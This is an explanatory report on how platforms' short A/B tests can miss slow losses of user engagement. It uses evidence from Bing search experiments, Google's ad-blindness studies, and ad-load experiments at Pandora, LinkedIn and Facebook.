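# Does optimizing for short-term engagement cost platforms their users? The evidence from company experiments

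## What platforms measure, and why a short test can mislead

Social networks, video sites and search engines use software to pick a few items from thousands of posts, videos or web pages and rank them for each user. Companies tune this software by experiment. They try a change on some users for a week or two, measure clicks, views, time spent or revenue, and usually keep the change if the numbers go up. Several companies have reported changes that did well in such tests but later reduced use or satisfaction. Google found this with the advertisements on its search pages, and YouTube stopped maximizing clicks for a related reason. People disagree about whether such losses give companies enough reason to stop harming their users, and much of that disagreement depends on what the companies measure and for how long.

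### How a ranked feed works

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which makes it the easiest feed to describe. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces what happens when a user opens the feed. The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will respond to each post. Filters run before and after this step to remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that other software has flagged as unsafe. Finally, the software mixes the ranked posts with advertisements.

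X's documentation (2026) lists fifteen actions whose probability its model estimates for every post, including liking it, replying to it, lingering on it and blocking its author. To determine the order of posts, the software multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for blocking, muting and reporting, and adds up the results. In the version that X released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026).

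An example with two invented posts and only those three actions shows how the weights affect ranking. The model gives the first post a 2% chance of a reply, a 1% chance of a repost and a 10% chance of a like, so its score is 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. The second post's chances are 0.5%, 3% and 30%, so it scores about 0.25 and appears lower in the feed. In August 2026 X published new weights, in which a reply counts 5.0. If the other two weights stay as they were, the first post now scores 0.16 and the second 0.205, and they swap places even though neither the posts nor the user has changed. Li and Gao describe predicting reactions as a forecasting task, and deciding what each reaction is worth as a judgment the platform makes.

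### The vocabulary

Most of the standard terms here come from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a one-day workshop. The 18 participants represented seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, and included former employees of an eighth platform. They spent eight hours arguing over 20 propositions that the organizers had drafted beforehand. The authors then added whatever public evidence they could find on each.

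The paper is an unusual source and needs some care. The discussion behind it was off the record, so when it relays that "multiple platforms reported" something, the only support is the word of unnamed practitioners, without data. Much of the public evidence comes from the internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, so it is weighted toward one company. The authors, some of whom work at LinkedIn and Pinterest, also state at the outset that they think platforms underuse signals other than engagement. Still, hardly anyone outside these companies can run such experiments, and few other public sources bring together the experience of people who have.

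*Engagement* here means anything a user does with an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching. *Retention* means users choosing to come back, which companies usually measure by counting daily or monthly active users, or sessions. A *quality score* rates an item the same way no matter who is looking at it, for instance on how informative it is or how much it resembles clickbait. Some scores come from paid raters, and others from software trained on the raters' labels. An *item-level survey* asks a user about one item, such as whether a video was worth their time. Platforms ask a small random sample of users and can then train a model to predict what everyone else would have answered.

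Click data is free, but platforms still have reason to ask users what they think, because clicks are ambiguous. Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the workshop paper, made this point in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. A click shows that someone opened an article, but not whether they were glad they did.

### A/B tests and holdouts

An A/B test is a randomized experiment on a live product. The company splits users at random into a control group, which keeps the existing version, and a treatment group, which gets the new one. Each user stays in the same group from visit to visit. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change. Microsoft has described a test on its search engine, Bing, with 10% of users in each group, running for two weeks.

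Companies rely on these tests because people are bad at predicting which changes will work. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, reported that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. The same team also reported that when Microsoft's property site tested six designs for a small "find a home" box, the winner raised revenue by almost 10%.

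A company running a test has to choose an end date and the metric it will use to pick the winner. To measure a change's longer-term effects, it can keep a *holdout*, a random group of users from whom it withholds the change, or a whole season of changes, for months or years while everyone else gets them.

### Four things "maximizing engagement" can mean

Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can use a measure as an objective at four different levels, and may use a different measure at each. Critics often write simply that platforms maximize engagement.

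| Level | What the company uses it for | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Target for a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdout goal | Team target over 6–12 months, measured against a holdout | Change in views, daily active users or quality |
| Launch test | Decision to release a feature, after 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
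| Ranking weight | Term in the formula that orders the feed | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

X's weight of 13.5 for a reply belongs in the bottom row, but we can't tell from it what X's managers ultimately want. In a separate essay, *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham writes that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, while the leadership cares most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of short-run engagement for a little more retention. That is one insider's generalization, and company goals have not always fit it. A 2016 email from Mark Zuckerberg, which a lawyer put before a Los Angeles jury, set a goal of raising time spent on the company's apps by 12% over three years. Zuckerberg told the court "we changed that," as Good Morning America (2026) reported.

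A team can hit its launch measure every two weeks and still leave the company worse off on the measure its directors care about. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, told Hendrix how hard it is to convince a colleague that a change that hurts their current numbers will be good in two years.

### The Bing ranking bug

The cleanest example is a Bing experiment in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues reported that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives used both figures to judge progress.

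Searches rose because people who did not find what they wanted rephrased the question and tried again. Revenue rose because the advertisements looked better next to bad results, so people clicked on them more. If Bing had judged changes by those two figures, the team wrote, "we would intentionally degrade quality to raise query share and revenue."

Their way out was to take the query count apart. The number of queries Bing handles in a month is a product of three terms:

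queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't be used to measure the change's effect. Queries per user, which rose, equals queries per session multiplied by sessions per user.

Queries per session is hard to interpret without knowing whether the search succeeded. A person may enter more queries because they are struggling, or fewer because they found the answer at once or gave up. If the search succeeded, fewer queries are better. Sessions per user is easier to interpret because it measures how often people choose to come back with something new to look for, which satisfied people should do more.

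Queries per user can rise even as users begin to leave. Suppose, using invented figures, that a user starts 10 sessions a month and types 2 queries in each, for a total of 20. The results then get worse, so the user types 2.3 queries per session but starts only 9.6 sessions. Total queries rise by 10%, to about 22, even though sessions have fallen by 4%.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of the criterion for its experiments. It also kept revenue in the criterion but limited its influence. Kohavi, Tang and Xu note in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on A/B tests, that revenue alone could lead a company to cover its site with ads.

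One thing is missing from the story of the bug, which is the ending. The 2012 paper does not report that the users who saw the bad results later searched less. It argues that they would have, by analogy with a shop that raises its prices and slowly loses customers. For evidence one has to go to Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, who did the same sort of damage on purpose. (What they call engagement is mostly sessions per user, in other words retention.)

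The three researchers, all then at Microsoft, enrolled 2.2 million users of a large, unnamed search engine in a 47-day experiment in early 2011. Half the users got an older and worse ranking algorithm. On the first day, they made 3.66 queries per session, against 3.57 in the control group. Their sessions per user also rose for three days before starting to fall. The fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant, so a one-week test would have shown more searching and no clear sign of harm.

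Averaged over all users, the harm was also small. Users with the worse algorithm were active on 4.500 days, against 4.515 in the control group, a third of a percent less, and they did not abandon the search engine at a higher rate. Most of them saw few of the bad results, since the top few links often stayed the same. The harm was larger for about 5,100 users who ran into badly degraded results after the third week. Their daily sessions fell by 5% within days and by as much as 20% at the worst point. Their total queries rose for about a week and then dropped below those of comparable users in the control group.

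Such losses can continue after their cause is gone. In another Bing experiment that Kohavi and colleagues describe, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and three months later they had still not fully returned to their earlier behavior. This is *user learning*, a lasting change in how people behave because of what a product showed them before.

Running a test longer sharpens the estimate for most measures, but not for sessions per user. The gap in session counts between light and heavy users widens as the days pass, and the added noise cancels the gain from more data. A sharper estimate requires more users per day, which a small company may not have. Sessions per user best reflects satisfaction, but it is also among the hardest measures to move by a detectable amount, so teams are tempted to rely on clicks instead. Greg Linden wrote on his blog, glinden (2012), that pop-up ads won their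 A/B tests when he was at Amazon and stayed up for months before anyone could show that they hurt revenue and customers' happiness.

Short tests are not usually wrong. Kohavi and colleagues looked for experiments in which a significant result had become significant in the opposite direction as users got used to a feature or tired of it, and found none. Significant effects more often grew with time. The danger in the Bing case came mostly from the choice of measure, because two weeks of data on sessions per user would have been far more informative than two weeks of data on revenue.

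### The self-correction claim

Microsoft did not want to keep the bug, even though it brought in money, because its analysts expected unhappy searchers to leave for a competitor. Technology executives make the same argument about their products in general. In February 2026, Zuckerberg testified in a lawsuit that accuses Meta of designing Instagram to addict children. If people feel they are not having a good experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" (Michigan Public, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, 2026). A week earlier, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the court that decisions that earn money at the expense of people's well-being are bad for the company in the long run (Huamani and Ortutay, *Instagram chief grilled over his previous use of 'addiction' to describe smartphones*, 2026).

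Both men had an obvious interest in saying so. The argument may be right all the same, and it is worth setting out properly. The *self-correction claim* is that companies will stop optimization that harms users because it eventually costs them money. It needs four things to be true:

1. Harm to users lowers their later use or spending.
2. The company can detect this.
3. Acting on it pays.
4. Continued use tracks what users value.

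In the search experiments, harm lowers use if people who get bad results search less or go elsewhere instead of putting up with them. To detect the harm, the company has to pick out a drop of perhaps a third of a percent and trace it to one of the many changes it makes in a year. Acting on it is profitable if the sessions saved are worth more than the income given up, which in the case of the bug was 30% of revenue per user, available immediately.

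If harm reduces use, and the company notices and finds that repairing the damage pays, it has a reason to protect use. Its users benefit only to the extent that use goes along with long-term user value, meaning what people get from a service over months or years, judged by what they would endorse on reflection. Stray told Hendrix there is a pretty good argument that somebody who returns to a product for months or years is getting something out of it. But Mosseri told the court that what Instagram calls problematic use, "someone spending more time on Instagram than they feel good about," definitely happens. A count of daily active users includes that person every day they open the app.

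## How Google measured users learning to ignore ads

Companies need to measure slow losses to correct them, but the usual two-week A/B test does this poorly. Google tried to solve this problem for ads on its search pages. Its analysts wanted to know whether people who repeatedly see poor ads gradually stop looking at any ads, a learned habit they call *ads blindness*. Good ads should make people more likely to look at ads and click on them, which they call *ads sightedness*.

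In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of Google's search ads group described how they measured both and what Google changed as a result. They also wrote a shorter account for a data science blog, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Their claims were slightly more cautious than those of later writers, who have cited the work as proof that Google earns more by showing fewer ads. The difference matters for the self-correction claim.

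### Why a longer test is not enough

Running the same test for longer makes it hard to separate user learning from the change's direct effect, meaning what the new ads do to clicks on the day for anyone who sees them. If half the users keep the old ads for six months while the other half get the new ones, the difference between the groups at the end includes both effects. Hohnhold and colleagues found that learning is often much smaller than the direct effect, and that the direct effect changes during the test with the seasons and with other teams' software updates.

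In a hypothetical test, showing more ads on a page raises ad clicks by 10% in September. Over the next three months, users learn to pay less attention to ads, which reduces their clicks by 1.5%. But shoppers are more eager to buy in December, so without this learning the extra ads would now raise clicks by 12%. The test therefore shows a 10.3% increase, larger than in September, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that users had started paying more attention to ads.

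Hohnhold and colleagues report that correcting for the season with statistics was "basically impossible". Many factors could change the direct effect. Most of them don't interact with the change under test, but a few do, and analysts can't tell beforehand which. Even a model that handled all this would be too unreliable for a large business decision, because the effect being measured is so small that the conclusions would depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

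### Comparing users who see the same thing

They made progress by changing the experiment. In an *A/A test*, both groups get the same product. Google normally runs such tests to catch faults, since a difference between two groups who see the same thing suggests that something is wrong with the experiment. Here that difference is exactly what the analysts want to find. The simpler of their two designs has three stages:

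1. *Pre-period.* Both groups see the same ads, and the analysts check that they behave alike.
2. *Treatment period.* One group gets the changed ads, usually for about three months.
3. *Post-period.* Both groups see the same ads again, and the analysts compare them.

In the post-period, the season, the software and the ads are the same for both groups, so none of these can explain a difference in how often they click. If the group that spent three months with extra ads now clicks 2% less often than the other, that earlier exposure caused the difference. Hohnhold and colleagues found that this method gave reliable and repeatable measurements for a wide variety of changes.

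The drawback is that the analysts see no results until the treatment ends, which they call "a real downer in practice". If a change does serious damage in its first month, they don't find out until the fourth month.

Their second design gets around this. Google recognizes a browser by its *cookie*, a small file that the site stores there, and in an ordinary test each cookie stays in its group throughout. The analysts add another group that also gets the changed ads, but they redraw it every day from a large pool of cookies that otherwise see the old ones. Somebody in today's draw will almost certainly be back on the old ads tomorrow. On any given day, then, two groups are looking at the same changed ads. One has had them for weeks, and the other has hardly ever seen them. This is the *cookie-day* design, and Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for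 Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*, write the calculation in one line, which in words is:

learning by day t = (clicks on day t by users who have had the change since day 0) − (clicks on day t by users who first get it that day)

If on day 60 the first group clicks on 4.85% of the ads it sees and the second on 5.00%, long exposure has lowered the click rate by 3%. The analysts can repeat this comparison every day to see how the difference grows.

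*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a method that doesn't require drawing a new group of users each day. It compares how much the treated users have changed since their first day with how much the control users have changed over the same days. But its statistical model assumes that the direct effect is constant, and Google's team had found that they could not rely on that assumption. In the December example, the method would count the shoppers' enthusiasm as learning. Simionato and colleagues, who work with Huawei, also simulated 100 short tests and found that the method's confidence intervals were about 40% wider than those of the cookie-day method. Their own refinement, which pools all the groups of users that entered on different days, produced intervals half as wide as the cookie-day method's.

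All of these methods measure groups of users rather than individuals. If clicks fall by 3%, the calculation above gives the same result whether everyone looks at ads slightly less or a few people have stopped looking at them altogether.

### How much of the loss a short test sees

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number of ads and the way Google ranks them. In each case the users' readiness to click drifted away from where it began and approached a new level. The levels differed, since some changes gave users better ads and others worse, but the speed was roughly the same. A formula with this shape is

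U(t) = L(1 − exp(−t/T))

where U(t) is the learned change after t days, L is the eventual change, and T is the *time constant*, the number of days it takes to get 63% of the way there. L is negative for blindness and positive for sightedness.

If T is 91 days, then on the last day of a 14-day test t/T is 0.154 and exp(−0.154) is 0.857, so users have made about 14% of the eventual change. The average over the whole test, which analysts usually use, is only about 7% of L because users had learned less on the earlier days. The next table gives the same shares for other time constants.

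| Time constant T | Share of L on day 14 | Average share over days 0–14 | Share of L on day 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 63% | 37% | over 99% |
| 30 days | 37% | 20% | 95% |
| 91 days | 14% | 7% | 63% |
| 180 days | 7% | 4% | 40% |

Suppose a change raises ad revenue by 3% immediately but eventually reduces it by 5% through blindness, again with T at 91 days. A two-week test shows a gain of about 2.6%, so the team launches the change. Daily revenue falls below its old level after about 83 days and ends up about 2% lower. But because of the early gains, for almost seven months the company's total revenue since launch stays above what it would have been without the change. A manager with a six-month revenue target would therefore have reason to launch it, even knowing that it would eventually lose money.

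Slow learning also makes it less reassuring that Kohavi's team at Microsoft found no significant results that later reversed. If users of other products learn about as slowly as in this illustration, a test lasting a few weeks would almost never detect such a reversal, even if reversals were common.

Users also keep learning after three months. *Novelty and Primacy* points out that when an effect is still growing or shrinking as a test ends, analysts can't read the long-term effect off the daily figures. They have to fit a curve and extend it. With T at 91 days, they would estimate L by multiplying the gap at three months by 1.6, the gap on day 28 by 3.8, or the gap on day 14 by 7, and the random error grows by the same factor. This is a good reason to run long studies. It also means that the "long-term effect" in such work is partly a projection, which is right only if users go on learning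 along the same curve after the study ends.

### Predicting the loss from the quality of the ads

Google can't run a three-month study for every change it considers, so Hohnhold and colleagues built a model that predicts learning from things a short test can measure. The two that mattered were the ads' relevance to the search and the quality of the *landing page*, the page an ad leads to. Users became more willing to click after seeing or clicking on good ads, and less willing after bad ones. This makes sense because users can't be sure an ad will be useful before they click, so they judge by the ads they tried before.

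With the model, a team can use an ordinary short test to judge a change such as a new rule for choosing ads. The team measures the rule's direct effect on clicks and revenue, and how the rule changes relevance and landing-page quality. The model predicts the learned effect from the changes in relevance and landing-page quality, and the team judges the rule by the sum of the direct effect and the predicted learned effect. Google used the model in this way to write a long-term criterion for its ad experiments.

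The model's weak point is that it had little data to learn from, because each three-month study supplies only one data point. Hohnhold and colleagues remark on the curious situation of having "extremely small data at Google". With so few points and many possible explanations, some explanation will always fit by chance. The usual safeguard is to hide one study, fit the model to the rest and check whether it predicts the hidden one. But if four of ten studies tested minor variations on the same idea, hiding one of them is a weak test, because the model is still fitted to the other three. The researchers recommend hiding such related studies together. They also chose models simple enough for a person to understand, partly because this rules out many of the chance fits.

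The model does not cover changes to how ads look. They were missing from the studies behind it, and the team found them much harder to model. This is a large gap. If Google made its ads look more like ordinary search results, people would click on more of them by mistake. But a model based only on ad relevance and landing page quality would predict no loss of trust, because neither would have changed.

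### Could the cookies be to blame?

Google's experiments track cookies, which represent people imperfectly because people delete them and use several browsers and devices. After three months, a fixed group contains only the cookies that still exist, and their owners may not be typical. If those cookies differ in this respect from the ones drawn each day, the two groups could click at different rates even if no users had learned anything.

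Hohnhold and colleagues say people often ask whether cookie biases, rather than learning, could explain their results. They answer partly with checks. They used *negative controls*, which are comparisons that should show no effect, and looked for a *dose-response relationship*, in which a stronger treatment produces more learning. They also used the pre-period to check whether the groups were alike to begin with. Their favorite argument comes from the quality model. They ask "why should quality reliably predict cookie biases?", since the measured effects rise and fall with the quality of the ads.

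These checks are strong evidence that the effect is not an artifact of the method, but weaker evidence that Google measured its size correctly. When someone in the fixed group deletes their cookie, Google treats the browser as new and may show it the old ads. Someone who uses a second device may also regularly see the old ads there. Both would dilute the treatment and shrink the measured learning. If they shrank it by a similar proportion in every study, better ads would still go with more clicking, stronger treatments would still have larger effects, and the negative controls would still show nothing. The true effects could well be larger than the ones Google measured.

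### The auction change and the cut on phones

The first big decision to come out of this work was to change how Google ranked ads in the auction where advertisers compete for space. Advertisers bid an amount for each click, but the highest bid does not automatically win because search engines also weight bids by the quality of each ad, as the UK's competition authority explains in *Appendix Q on exploitation of market power in search and display*. In 2011 Google changed its ranking function to account for the long-term impact of showing a given ad, which put more emphasis on whether users were satisfied after they clicked.

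This example uses made-up numbers and is not Google's formula. One advertiser bids $2.00 per click, and 5% of the people who see the ad click on it, so each showing is worth 10 cents to Google. A second bids $1.50 and gets clicks from 6%, so each showing is worth 9 cents. The first ad wins on immediate revenue. Now suppose its landing page disappoints people, and those who visit it click on fewer ads afterwards, which costs Google 2 cents per showing in lost future clicks. The first ad is then worth 8 cents, and the second wins. Without this correction, the first advertiser pays a price that leaves out the damage, while Google and other advertisers bear the cost. Google needs an estimate of the damage before it can charge for it, and it got one from the long-term studies.

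The second decision was to show fewer ads on phones. Hohnhold and colleagues saw strong learning effects there, and over two years Google cut the *ad load* (the number of ads a user sees) on its mobile search pages by about 50%. Google made similar adjustments on some other websites that it supplies with ads.

Google reduced the ads it showed in a series of launches, one of which also served as an experiment. It extended the change to another tenth of its traffic each week for ten weeks, and kept a holdout. Once the launch was complete, all ten groups saw the same reduced set of ads, but the first had been seeing it for nine weeks longer than the last. In every group, the share of ads that people clicked on jumped on the first day because the remaining ads were better on average. It then kept rising as users learned that ads were worth looking at again. It had risen further in the groups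 that started earlier, and since all the groups now saw the same ads, only the extra weeks of experience could explain the difference. This is the same logic as the post-period, applied to a real launch in which users learned to pay more attention to ads, as Google wanted.

### What the cut did to revenue

Greg Linden summarized the research in a 2022 blog post, *Focus on the Long-term*. He wrote that Google "makes more money in the long-term" by showing fewer ads, and that too many ads lower retention.

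Google's analysts were more guarded on the first point. In a passage from the body of their paper, quoted by Gwern (2017) in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, Hohnhold and colleagues "estimated" that users would respond so well to the mobile cut that "the long-term revenue change would be a net positive". That estimate relied on their measurements of learning. Their blog post also describes a positive business impact. The phrase "long-term neutral, or even positive" comes from the paper's abstract and describes what might happen if the internet at large carried fewer ads. Neither the abstract nor the blog post gives a figure for the gain, or for any revenue that Google gave up in the meantime.

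Where could the extra money have come from? Hohnhold and colleagues split revenue into six terms, much as the Bing team had split up its query count:

revenue = users × tasks per user × queries per task × ads per query × clicks per ad × cost per click

A task is something a user wants to find out, and may take several queries. Cutting the ad load lowers the number of ads per query, while ads sightedness raises the number of clicks per ad. If annoyed users had been leaving Google or turning to it less often, fewer ads should also have raised the number of users and the number of tasks per user, but in its search ads experiments the team had "not measured a statistically-significant learned effect" on either. The team suspects that this is because Google already paid attention to quality, and mentions that experiments on other sites do find effects on overall use.

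This bears directly on Linden's second point, about retention. The users in Google's experiments did not measurably leave, but they ignored the ads. This hurt Google because it sells clicks. Another company could annoy its users just as much without a similar loss if what it sells does not depend on their goodwill.

An effect can be real without being statistically significant. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, worse search results cut active days by only a third of a percent. Google's experiments might have missed a loss that small, even if it cost the company a lot of money.

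Gwern, who writes about statistics and tested ads on a personal website, thinks the effect on use must have been large. If Google halves the number of ads, each remaining ad needs twice as many clicks to make up for it. But the chart of the ten-week launch shows clicks per ad rising by 20% at most. With users and tasks roughly constant, the rest must have come from more queries per task. Gwern estimates that people may have searched 50–70% more.

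The arithmetic is right, but it wrongly combines 20% from one launch with 50% for the whole series. Suppose Google made the cut in four equal steps. Each would remove about 16% of the ads then showing, and a 19% rise in clicks per ad would make up for that without any extra searching, because 0.84 × 1.19 is almost exactly 1. Gwern also assumes that the price of a click stayed the same, but it may have changed. The objection is still valid in one respect, because Google's analysts reported a combined result for revenue, and outsiders can't tell how much each term contributed.

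The learning curve also covers only people who are still around to see ads, so it leaves out those who have left. Simionato and colleagues simulated how this can hide a loss. They took two weeks of click data from 41,768 users of a service, all of whom had seen the same product. They added an artificial burst of ad clicks that faded away to half of these users, and made some of that half disappear over time. An ordinary one-week analysis showed a gain of 0.32 on their scale, and the long-term effect per active user was close to zero, at 0.02. The loss, at −0.70, appeared only when they added up the clicks over users' whole remaining time on the service, counting those who left as zero. They built the departures into the data themselves, so the simulation doesn't show how often this happens. But it does show that a company has to count its users separately, as Google did, before it can treat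 an effect on clicks as the whole effect.

### Good management, or years of too many ads?

Google arguably deserves credit for the mobile cut. Its analysts suspected a harm that their tests could not detect, invented a way to measure it, and persuaded the company to remove half the ads from a product that depends on ad revenue.

Google was showing about twice as many ads on phones as its own analysis turned out to favor, even though few companies had more data, more statisticians or a stronger financial interest in getting the number right. The extra ads irritated users and, if the revenue estimate is right, also lost Google money. In another passage that Gwern quotes, Hohnhold and colleagues call choosing ads by short-term revenue "the obvious and easy thing to do". They explain that Google had used short-term measures of user satisfaction as a stand-in because it had no way to measure the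 long-term impact.

The lack of a method excuses Google only up to a point, because long-term studies had already played a crucial part in its 2011 auction change. Gwern dates the main mobile experiments to 2013 and 2014, so for about two years Google could have measured the damage on phones but apparently had not yet done so, or had not yet acted on it. In its defense, search on phones was still new, and Google could not copy the right number of ads for a small screen from the desktop.

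It also isn't certain that Google had been showing too many ads. It may have learned more about which ads to drop than about how many. A simple limit on the number of ads lets through a misleading ad with a high bid and excludes a useful one with a low bid. Once Google could estimate the harm done by each kind of ad, it could remove the worst, and perhaps half of all the ads were not worth showing. If so, the old ad load was a reasonable choice for a company that could not yet tell good ads from bad ones well enough, though it was still bad for the people who saw them.

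Both readings fit what Google has reported. On either one, the loss was not visible in the company's accounts, which is the point that matters most for the self-correction claim. Google needed months of a specially designed experiment to detect it, and in the meantime its ordinary tests could keep favoring more ads. Linden concludes that most websites, which have no such experiments, show more ads than is good for their long-term profits. Google's results make that plausible, but they come from one company's search pages and from employees with an interest in the story. Experiments at other companies are a better guide to how widely Linden's conclusion holds.

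## What other experiments found about ad load

Linden concludes that most websites show more ads than is good for their profits. This can be true only if extra ads reduce use or clicks by more than a short test reveals, and if that loss outweighs the money the ads bring in. Pandora, LinkedIn, Facebook and an unnamed search engine have each varied the ads people saw for two months or more. In most of these experiments ads reduced use slightly, but on the search engine they seem to have increased it. Google's team had estimated that showing fewer ads on mobile search would raise revenue, but none of these companies' researchers reported a similar result.

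### Pandora's 21 months of varied ads

Pandora is an internet radio service whose free version plays ads between songs. From June 2014 to April 2016 it ran an experiment on almost 35 million listeners, which Goli, Huang and colleagues describe in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024). Three of the four authors released a first version in 2018, and one of them, David Reiley, works for Pandora.

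Pandora assigned listeners at random to three, four or six ad breaks an hour. The number of ads per break was one, two, or alternated between one and two, which made nine combinations. A large control group kept the usual four breaks an hour, with an average of 1.5 ads per break. Everyone stayed in the same group throughout. The heaviest schedule had 12 ads an hour and the lightest had 3, but listeners heard about 5.0 and 2.7, because Pandora often had no suitable ad to play and changed the schedule only in its mobile app, where about 80% of listening took place.

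In the final month, people listened 2.1% less for every additional ad per hour. Across the nine groups, listening fell almost linearly with the number of ads per hour, so the total number of ads mattered far more than how Pandora divided them into breaks.

This loss built up slowly. The *elasticity* of listening (the percentage change in listening when the number of ads rises by 1%) was about −0.02 at the start and −0.07 at the end, and the effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. A test lasting a month or two would have measured about a third of the eventual loss.

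Google's users had kept searching but clicked on fewer ads, whereas most of Pandora's lost listening came from people staying away. People who used Pandora on fewer days accounted for 42% of the loss, and people who did not use it at all in the final month accounted for 40%. The other 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they used it. This is direct evidence for the first condition of the self-correction claim, that harm to users lowers their later use.

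Pandora could not have measured the loss from its ordinary records. Goli and colleagues tried, applying several standard methods for estimating cause and effect without an experiment to the 18 million listeners in the control group. Their estimates of the lost hours were too high by a factor of 1.7 to 5.5. One reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad. People who listen all day run out of ads, so it looks as though having fewer ads made them listen more.

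One more ad per hour raised the share of listeners who subscribed to the ad-free version, at $4.99 a month, by 0.14 percentage points. It also lowered the share who listened at all by 0.34 points, so more than two people left for each one who subscribed. Listeners aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those under 25 to respond by subscribing, while younger listeners were more likely to leave.

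The gain in subscriptions also arrives before the full loss of listening. A second Pandora experiment varied the ad load for more than seven million users over 18 months (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*). Subscriptions settled at their new level in less than six months, but listening took more than a year. A manager who reviewed the change after six months would see nearly all of the new subscribers but only part of the lost listening.

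The researchers' agreement with Pandora kept them from publishing whether more ads would have raised its revenue despite the lost listening, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The control group heard 3.6 ads an hour, so one more is an increase of 28%. Even with 2.1% less listening, Pandora would play about 25% more ads in total, and it would earn more unless the price of an ad fell a lot. Its main problem may have been finding advertisers, since it filled only about 69% of the slots in its existing schedule.

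### LinkedIn's members adapt at different speeds

LinkedIn copied Google's method more closely. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (2019), Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, all LinkedIn employees, varied the minimum gap between two ads in the mobile feed from three to nine, with six as the default. About a million members saw each spacing all the time. As in Google's cookie-day design, a comparison pool of about 50 million members saw each spacing with a probability of only 0.42%. The team tracked member accounts instead of cookies, so people who delete their cookies could not distort the result.

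After about three months, showing more ads still raised revenue, but it also lowered the click rate and reduced interactions with the feed. Members who saw more ads had also learned to click less, which gradually reduced the extra revenue. This learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one, but it had not leveled off when the team reported its results. Pandora's experience suggests that three months may be far too short to see all of it.

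The least active members changed their behavior the most. People who open LinkedIn daily adjusted quickly to the new spacing and then behaved much as before. Occasional visitors took longer to adjust, and with dense ads, fewer and fewer of them interacted with the feed. Total interactions showed no such decline because daily users produce most of them, so a company that tracked only the total would have missed the gradual loss of occasional users.

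### Facebook with and without ads

Since 2013, Facebook has shown no newsfeed ads to a small group of users, 0.5% of the total in 2022. It assigns people to this group at random when they open an account, so they have never had ads there. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) compared this group with ordinary users. Four of the seven authors work for Meta, Facebook's parent company, and a fifth did during the research.

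Users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than users who didn't. To find out whether they also valued it less, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2024 draft) offered each of 53,083 people in 13 countries a single amount between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. Each answer had a 2% chance of taking effect, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

The median user with ads wanted $31.04 to give up Facebook, and the median user without ads wanted $31.95. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The confidence interval runs from ads lowering the median by $3.06 to ads raising it by $1.25, so ads reduced Facebook's value to the median user by at most about a tenth. That maximum loss of $3.06 is close to the average of $3.18 Facebook was earning per user per month worldwide, but only about a fifth of the $16.10 it was earning in the United States and Canada.

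The survey reached only people who still used Facebook, so it would have missed anyone the ads had driven away. But there is little sign that ads drove people away, since the typical account in both groups was more than 11 years old, and accounts with ads were slightly older on average.

Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) used the same holdout in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* and estimated the loss at 2.0 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.62 minutes on Instagram. All nine authors worked on Meta's behalf in the US Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against the company.

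University researchers with no such ties to Meta found a similarly weak response. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension on their computers. After six weeks of observation, the extension began hiding most ads from some of them, which reduced the share of ads in what they saw by 82%. Over the next six weeks, these users spent 6% more time on Facebook, or about 40 seconds more a day. The increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was in two others that reduced the influence of extremely heavy users. It did not grow over the following 13 weeks.

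The same experiment also tested ad quality. For another group, the extension kept the number of ads the same but replaced many of them with ads Facebook had picked for someone else. This had no clear effect on how much people used Facebook in the first six weeks, but over 19 weeks their time on the site fell by 13%. That drop was about twice as large as the increase from hiding most ads, and it appeared only after people had had time to learn what the ads were like.

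Neither change had a statistically significant effect on how much people wanted to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks, but the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. The extension also didn't work on phones. The researchers recruited through Facebook ads, so everyone in the study had responded to at least one ad and may mind ads less than the average user.

### Search ads that people seem to want

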